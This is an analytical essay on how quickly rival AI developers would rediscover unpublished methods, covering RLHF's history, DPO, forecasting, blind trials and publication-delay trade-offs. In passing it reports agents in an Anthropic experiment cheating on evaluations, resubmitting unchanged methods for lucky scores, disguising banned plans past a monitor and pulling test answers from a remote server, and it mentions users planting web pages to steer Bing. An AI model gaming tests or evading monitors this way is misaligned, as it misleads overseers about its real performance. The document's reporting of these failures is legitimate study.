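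But Böhm and colleagues worked on one task with 500 articles, rather than building a general assistant, and did not fine-tune the large language model they used to read the text. Going from there to InstructGPT took money, contractors and a belief that the method would work on every kind of request. No group unconnected with the 2017 authors is known to have taken that step before ChatGPT. The evidence therefore supports a fairly high rediscovery rate for the idea but gives little basis for estimating the rate for the finished method.

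The absence of other laboratories is also weak evidence, because Google and Meta could use the published method and had no need to rediscover it. Their inaction suggests that they did not yet see its value. Less than eight months after ChatGPT showed that value, Meta released Llama 2, whose chat version it trained with RLHF.

Keeping RLHF secret from 2017 would have delayed Meta and Google only if they could not have worked out the method themselves after trying ChatGPT. They would have known that training on human feedback was a likely explanation for ChatGPT's behavior, and they would have had the Darmstadt paper and the older work on preferences. So publishing RLHF probably gave those rivals months rather than years of extra use. Secrecy would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, and that release accounts for most of the harm in Habryka's estimate.

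### What could have replaced it

Even if nobody else had developed RLHF, companies could have made useful chatbots in other ways. Google published FLAN in September 2021, and a collaboration led by Hugging Face published T0 a month later. Both were trained on existing language tasks that researchers had rewritten as instructions, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. At least two other groups were working on models that follow instructions before OpenAI published InstructGPT.

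Ouyang and colleagues compared the approaches by training copies of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. Each figure below is how often contractors preferred a model's answers to those of GPT-3 after step 1 alone, supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's own examples.

| Training | Preferred to the supervised version |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (all three steps) | 73% |
| FLAN data | 30% |
| T0 data | 27% |

FLAN and T0 did about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt. Their weakness was probably the data, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. A rival could have fixed this by hiring people to write better examples. But OpenAI's supervised model, which was trained on such examples, still lost to InstructGPT nearly three times out of four. Imitation alone would have produced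 a usable but noticeably worse product. OpenAI ran these tests on its own customers' prompts, which may favour its method.

Habryka thought RLHF mattered most for controlling a chatbot, including stopping it from saying controversial things. The InstructGPT results offer little support for this view. The supervised model produced the least toxic text of the models tested, although people liked its answers least, perhaps because they were very short. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. But OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so these results don't show what RLHF can do when developers use it to prevent harm.

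OpenAI's next models are a closer comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, without a reward model, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. Others thought ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002, but OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model or its data.

The lack of excitement about the earlier models also doesn't show whether ChatGPT's new interface or its new training mattered to customers. Another participant pointed out that instruction-following models had been available to programmers for months without causing a boom, and credited ChatGPT's simple chat window. But text-davinci-003, which used the new training, came out only days before ChatGPT, so customers got the new interface and the new training almost together.

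Habryka's most vivid evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users soon after its launch in February 2023. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, Habryka argued that supervised training had produced a chatbot too erratic to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. The commenter said that Bing repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, though both were trained without RLHF. Bing could also search the web, and users were deliberately planting pages to steer its answers. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, so the comparison was between different models as well as different training. One bad chatbot is weak evidence that no company could have made a good one without RLHF.

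Later research produced more substitutes. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which people write comments on a model's answer. The model writes several revised answers, a scoring function picks the one that best follows the comments, and ordinary supervised training teaches the model to produce similar answers. In one test, the largest GPT-3 followed such feedback 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%, so the method did not depend on RLHF. Models about twenty-five times smaller did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the method would not have been much use before GPT-3.

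Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in May 2023, removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The formula in step 3 has a known best solution, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β). Rearranging this gives the score in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(answer) = β × log(π(answer) / ρ(answer)) + a constant

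The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when developers put this expression into the formula for comparing two answers. They can then train the language model directly on people's choices. Meta used this method, direct preference optimization (DPO), for the Llama 3 models it released in July 2024.

DPO supports Christiano's claim that developers had easier ways to get most of the benefit. But DPO is derived from the RLHF formula and needs the same kind of human comparisons. It shows that companies could have done without the reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of training on preferences without the earlier work.

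### Which facts would move the estimate

The most useful thing to learn would be how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Researchers could train the same base model in two ways, once on good conversations alone and once with RLHF, and give both versions to ordinary users and to people trying to make them misbehave. If RLHF accounted for a tenth of the success, Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks for ChatGPT would imply about 6–11 days for RLHF. If users abandoned the version trained without RLHF, his estimate of 4–8 weeks for RLHF would look too low.

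Internal records from Google, Meta and Microsoft would help to estimate when rivals would have developed the method on their own. Evidence that a team with no link to the 2017 authors was already training a chatbot on human preferences in 2022 would support Christiano. Habryka's case would be stronger if a team had read the paper and rejected the method as impractical, because that would show that publication had not been enough to make rivals want it. Microsoft's account of how it trained Bing would settle whether Bing is relevant to the argument.

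The companies' spending plans from before November 2022 would show how much of the later boom they had already decided on, but not how many weeks a billion dollars speeds up AI development. Christiano and Habryka had no data on the speedup. Even a developer that could settle every question about RLHF's history would still have an estimate uncertain by a factor of three to five.

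## Estimating rediscovery time before publishing

Before publishing a method, a developer needs to estimate k, the monthly rate at which a rival would get the method without the publication. It can base the estimate on its own unpublished methods, other groups' publications, forecasts, and blind trials in which people or AI systems are given only the problem. Each source has different weaknesses, so it is worth using more than one.

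### The developer's own record

Every large AI developer has methods it never published. For each method, staff can record when it first worked and when a rival first showed signs of having it. If no rival has shown signs, staff can record the date they last checked.

Suppose a developer has ten such methods. Rivals matched four of them after 2, 5, 7 and 14 months, and the other six are still unmatched after 18 months. The four took 7 months on average, but that leaves out the six unmatched methods. Ablon and Bogart's calculation for software flaws counts all the time observed, which is 28 months for the four and 108 for the six. That gives four matches in 136 months, or one every 34 months.

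For a method that takes 3 months to rebuild from the paper and stays useful for 24, publishing gives rivals 4.3 extra months of use if they would otherwise have taken 7 months on average to rediscover it. If they would have taken 34 months on average, publishing gives them 14.3 extra months.

With only four matches, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about 13 months to about 125. The range for leakage is much narrower, 8.4 to 18.9 months, because the method goes out of date after two years whatever the rival does. Even a record with no matches can put a lower bound on the average wait. If ten methods had all gone 18 months unmatched, the average would probably be at least 60 months, since a shorter average would have produced a match at least 95% of the time.

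Rivals keep secrets too, so a developer will miss some matches. If rivals had secretly found two of the six methods recorded as unmatched in month 10, the true record would be six matches in 120 months, or an average wait of 20 months. The developer also tends to withhold the methods it thinks rivals are far from finding, so its record will overstate the wait for an ordinary method.

The rate may not be constant either. In the example, rivals made three matches in the first seven months, which covered 63 months of exposure, and only one in the remaining 73 months of exposure. That could be chance, but BUSBY's software flaws followed the same pattern. A method that has gone a year unmatched probably has more than the 34-month average left before a rival matches it.

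Leaks belong in this record, because k includes them, but the developer should list them separately in case its security changes. Leaks are also getting harder to recognise. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* points out that a departing engineer can now describe a system and its failure modes to an AI model from memory, and the model will produce a working approximation. Because the engineer copied no files, the former employer would probably mistake the result for a rediscovery. The article recommends that companies log what they tried and rejected, to support legal claims. That log would also supply the dates this estimate needs.

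### Prior art

Patent examiners search earlier publications, known as prior art, to decide whether an invention would have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. A developer can do a similar search by listing the ideas its method depends on, checking which are public, and counting the groups that have all of them and are working on the same problem.

The result is a count of groups, and turning it into a rate requires guessing how fast one group works. A high count means somebody will probably find the method soon, but a particular rival may wait much longer if the finder keeps it secret.

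Whether rivals have the results a method builds on often matters more than how many groups want to solve the problem. The parallel inventions among AI developers mostly grew out of the same published papers. If a method depends on a result that only its developer has, no rival is in a position to develop it yet, and the developer also has to estimate how long rivals would need to find that result.

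Companies rarely announce what they are working on, so the count will miss some groups. It may also include groups that have stopped looking, as the German physicists did with graphite. Someone who already knows the method will see its ingredients throughout the literature, so a fairer test is to ask a colleague who does not know it to read the public literature and list the ten most promising next steps. If the method is on the list, rivals could well be trying it already.

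### Forecasts scored later

Before publication, staff can also write down their estimate of the chance that a rival will publish or release the same method within some period. The developer later scores these forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

Once the developer publishes a method, it can no longer see whether rivals would have found it independently, so it can only check its forecasts for methods that it holds back for a while. A routine six-month delay would let it check whether rivals found each paper's method within six months.

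Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 methods a 50% chance that rivals will match it within six months, and rivals match five. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.19 from forecasting 25% for each method. A 50% chance over six months implies an average wait of 8.7 months, and a 25% chance implies 20.9 months. For the method with a three-month rebuilding time and a two-year life, lowering the forecast from 50% to 25% raises the estimated leakage from 5.6 months to 11.5.

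Six-month tests are much less useful for the slow cases, which account for most of the expected leakage. If a rival would take 30 months on average to find a method, it has only an 18% chance of finding it in the first six, so the test will usually give the same result as for a method the rival would never find. Forecasts over two or three years would distinguish the two cases, but the field would have changed by the time the developer scored them.

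Forecasters also have to know something about the method. Insiders already do, but they usually have a stake in the decision, and every outsider who hears the details adds to the leak rate. Telling outsiders only the problem and the size of the improvement would reduce that risk, but would make their forecasts somewhat less accurate.

### Blind trials

In a blind trial, the developer gives the problem to people or AI agents who have never heard of the method and counts how many find it or one equally good. This is the most direct of the four approaches, and AI agents have made it cheap to run.

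Suppose three of 20 agents find the method. Each attempt then has about a 15% chance of success, and a rival that made ten similar attempts would have an 80% chance of finding it at least once. If none of the 20 agents find it, the result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 14% per attempt, which would give the same rival a 78% chance.

The wording of a problem can give away much of the answer, as Diffie and Hellman's paper did for the inventors of RSA. A developer could therefore run the trial twice, giving agents the specific question that led to the method in one run and only the general goal, such as making a model more honest, in the other. If agents succeed only with the specific question, a rival that hasn't thought of it is far from finding the method.

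Scoring can also overstate how easily rivals would find the method. An agent may rank the right idea twelfth out of 30, and a rival with limited computing power would never reach it. Participants should have to rank their ideas, or get one working, before anyone compares the ideas with the real method. Judges who know the answer may read it into a vague proposal, so they should also compare each proposal with a few decoy methods that the developer did not use.

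Agents used to estimate rediscovery time may have already seen the method. A developer's own models could have seen it in internal documents or code, and a recent outside model could have been trained on web rumours about it. An older model is less likely to have seen it but is weaker than the one a rival would use. Sending the problem to another company's model also reveals a little to that company.

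### AI systems and unpublished results

In the best-known case of an AI system reaching an unpublished result, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread. The cf-PICIs build part of a virus particle and take its tail, the part that injects DNA into a cell, from different viruses. Before sharing this publicly, the group put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on language models that proposes hypotheses. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reported that the system returned several suggestions after two days, one of them correct. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), the Google and Imperial researchers wrote that the question had taken years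 to resolve experimentally.

Comparing two days with ten years is misleading because the human team spent much of its time on experiments that proved the idea, while the system only had to suggest it. The system also drew on "private documents submitted manually", according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, which doesn't describe their contents.

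The underlying findings were public too. In 2023 the group had published its finding that these elements take tails from viruses, though it then thought the viruses had to be infecting the same cell. Penadés said that everything had already been published "but in different bits" and that the system put the pieces together. The system may even have had an advantage if it overlooked this supposed limit, which had held the researchers back.

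The question was also a good hint. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* describes it as how cf-PICIs spread across so many bacterial species, which presupposes that they do. So the case resembles that of a rival that has read a developer's earlier papers and knows exactly what the developer is working on. Such a rival may come up with the idea very quickly. The case gives no rate of rediscovery, because it is a single question chosen by people who already knew the answer.

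An Anthropic experiment tested methods closer to those that AI developers withhold. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had not seen.

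The agents could search the web and began with a literature survey, so this was not a blind trial. They mostly improved on what they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences between answers, mostly with DPO. If rivals use similar agents, they will probably converge on the same methods and quickly rediscover any that are a small step from a well-known paper.

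Agents can find more unusual methods when required to. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another language model rated as novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel method generalised much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A blind trial that uses only an agent's default approach could therefore miss methods that a rival would find by requiring novelty.

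The team also tested whether agents do better when given someone else's idea. They collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers and started 30 runs from them. Those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems with good public tests, an untested idea seems to be worth little to a rival with strong agents. But a developer who publishes a method also tells rivals that it works.

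In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the improved model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agent had nearly matched the result of a largely private process, though it may have used different techniques. A rival that can find a substitute this quickly gains less from reading about the original method. But the agent had chosen its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so the true gap may be larger. Anthropic's production training also has to do much more than pass one audit.

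Agents can also cheat, which would spoil a blind trial. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, and in a few it tried to disguise a banned plan. Anthropic said it had recently learned that Claude can take test answers from a remote server. An agent that found the developer's notes this way during a blind trial would appear to have rediscovered the method very quickly.

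Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a talk published on 13 November 2026 that confidentiality will become a less effective defence, according to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*, a summary of a Japanese business article. The article's explanation is that rivals will be able to use AI to develop the same technology instead of stealing it. That is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how far the wait falls. If it falls from 34 months to 12, publishing the method in the earlier example still adds 7.7 months of use.

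### Whose rediscovery rate rises most

Automated research should raise the rediscovery rate most for the developers that already lead, because they have the most computing power to run agents and can use their best models before anyone else. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #193* that Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, in the autumn to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Christiano also expects much faster capability gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

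Suppose that a leading laboratory and a follower would each have needed 20 months on average to find a method. Agents make the leader ten times as fast and the follower twice as fast, so their average waits fall to 2 and 10 months. Without agents, publication would have given each of them 11.2 more months of use. With agents, it gives the leader only 0.4 more months and the follower 6.5. Publication then does little to speed up the frontier, but the publisher still loses some of its lead over the companies behind it.

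The leader's tenfold gain is optimistic because agents can't speed up everything. If half of the 20 months went to experiments that have to wait for chips, the work would still take ten months even if agents did the rest instantly.

Rediscovery time also depends on the kind of method, because agents improve fastest where they can easily run a test that gives them a score to aim at. Chen and colleagues warn that harder safety failures may appear only during days of work, so safety research could speed up less than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. thezvi's *AI #194* mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that pattern holds, rivals will find a method's capability use sooner but its safety use not much sooner, which strengthens the argument for sharing methods whose safety use is separate from their capability use.

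### Picking a convenient rate

All four approaches leave room for choice, and the people choosing usually want a particular answer. Researchers want credit for their work, so they have a reason to believe that rivals are about to publish it. Executives who want to protect a product have a reason to believe that nobody else is close. Both could cite real figures from the record of ten methods, with researchers quoting 7 months, the average of the matched cases, and executives quoting 125 months, the top of the confidence interval.

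A company may also have reasons to give conflicting estimates. It may tell regulators that a safety method is too dangerous to share because rivals would take years to find it, while its researchers tell a conference that the idea was a natural next step.

Hindsight makes people underestimate how long rediscovery would take. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think the outcome was more predictable than people who don't know it do. A method that took a team two years of false starts can look like an obvious combination of three papers once someone has written it up. Inventors can also overestimate the wait if they remember how hard the work was and assume that nobody else could have done it.

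The simplest protection is for the developer to decide which methods belong in the record, and how to treat unmatched ones, before it has a particular paper in mind. Someone outside the team then estimates the rediscovery time as a range. To limit hindsight bias, colleagues can rank several possible approaches to the problem before they learn which one worked.

### From an estimate to a choice

A developer that has estimated k can publish the method immediately, publish it after a delay, share it in confidence, publish only the results, or keep quiet. The following example compares these options.

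A developer has a training method that makes models more honest and also better at following long instructions. A rival could rebuild it in three months, and it will be out of date in 24 months. Each extra month the rival uses it for capability does 3 units of harm. University researchers and other developers would use it for safety, which is worth 2 units a month, and would not find it themselves in that time. The rival's estimated average wait is 20 months.

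Publishing now gives others 21 months of safety use, worth 42 units. It also gives the rival 11.2 extra months, which subtract 33.6 units, so the net value is +8.4 units.

**Delay.** Publishing in month 6 cuts the safety use to 15 months, worth 30 units, and the rival's extra use to 6.7 months, which cost 20.2. The net value is +9.8. There is a formula for the best delay. A month of openness is worthwhile once the chance that the rival still lacks the method falls below s/c, the safety value of a month divided by its capability harm, which is two-thirds here. Allowing for the rebuilding time, the developer should publish after:

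best delay = ln(c/s) / k − r

With a 20-month wait, this means holding the paper for about five months. With a 34-month wait, the developer should hold it for nearly 11 months. With a 7-month wait, the result is negative, so the developer should publish at once.

A developer could instead publish once it sees that the rival has the method. If it always noticed immediately, this would be worth 16 units, because publishing would no longer help the rival. But if it missed the rival's discovery, it would never publish. This strategy beats the fixed delay only if the developer notices more than about 61% of the time.

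**Share in confidence.** The developer gives the method to a few trusted groups, who together achieve half of the safety benefit, or 21 units. They also add 1/40 per month to the leak rate, which gives the rival 2.8 extra months of use and does 8.5 units of harm. The net value is +12.5. According to a RAND framework for protecting algorithmic insights, compartmentalisation, or limiting what each person knows, is a core principle, but stronger protection costs an organisation more. Here, a group with only part of the method may not be able to use it. If the groups achieved only a third of the benefit, the net value would fall to +5.5.

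**Publishing the results without the recipe** means that the developer reports only that the method exists and how well it works. Safety researchers then know that the method is worth looking for and find it after 30 months on average, which is worth 15.0 units over the two years. The announcement also doubles the rival's rate of discovery, which subtracts 14.7 units and leaves a net value close to zero. If the announcement raised the rival's rate by only a quarter, the net value would be +10.3, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how much the rival learns from the result that it did not already suspect.

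The table repeats the calculation for the three estimates from the record of ten methods: 7 months using only the matched cases, 34 months using all the cases, and 20 months if rivals had secretly found two more.

| Option | 7-month wait | 20-month wait | 34-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +29.0 | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Delay six months | +24.9 | +9.8 | +2.1 |
| Share in confidence | +18.2 | +12.5 | +9.6 |
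| Publish results only | +5.1 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| Keep it secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that forgot the censored cases would publish at once, expecting to do 29 units of good, although the complete record implies slight net harm. Sharing in confidence is the safest choice here because it does fairly well at all three waits, provided the trusted groups can achieve half of the benefit. They might if a few large developers account for most of the world's AI use, but they probably couldn't if the method needs hundreds of researchers to test and improve it.

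Publishing results without the method suits some work much better than this example. When a test shows that a model deceives its users, the finding itself provides most of the benefit, and the people who need it don't have to know how the company trained the model. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so outsiders can follow progress from these figures without learning what produced it. But a rival also learns how far ahead OpenAI is, and may spend more as a result.

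### What developers do in practice

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Leakage can justify delaying the first kind of paper but is irrelevant to the second.

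A fixed six-month delay also doesn't adjust to how close rivals are. In the example, it is close to the best delay when rivals are 20 months away, but it loses about four units when they are seven months away and is too short when they are 34 months away. Its advantage is that no one has to estimate k, so no one can choose a convenient value.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, went much further. In November 2018 it announced it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy makes sense for a group that thinks its discoveries are dangerous and hard to repeat. Two years later MIRI said that the research behind the policy had largely failed. Most of the work is still private, so outsiders can't check whether anyone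 else has found the same things or how long it took.

It is harder to tell what the other developers withhold. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Some of it probably went unpublished because writing papers takes time, not because OpenAI chose to withhold it.

In 2026 the argument spread to what outsiders may publish. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that evaluators working inside their companies could report their main findings freely. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people interviewed by Reuters who said that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what those evaluators published. The companies worried that reports would expose trade secrets and that evaluators would take them to rivals.

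Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

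OpenAI's approach amounts to publishing results without the details needed to reproduce them. This works if the company removes only those details, but a company could also remove embarrassing findings and call them trade secrets. Readers who know that OpenAI made large cuts still can't tell whether it removed such findings. An outside expert who saw the full report could tell, and could also ask how soon rivals would have found each deleted detail.

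The other worry is the leak rate. The companies and evaluators discussed having laboratory staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The ban would stop an evaluator from comparing two companies' methods in the same week, but unless it also covered the months after a contract ends, an evaluator could finish at one company and start at its rival with the first company's methods fresh in mind.
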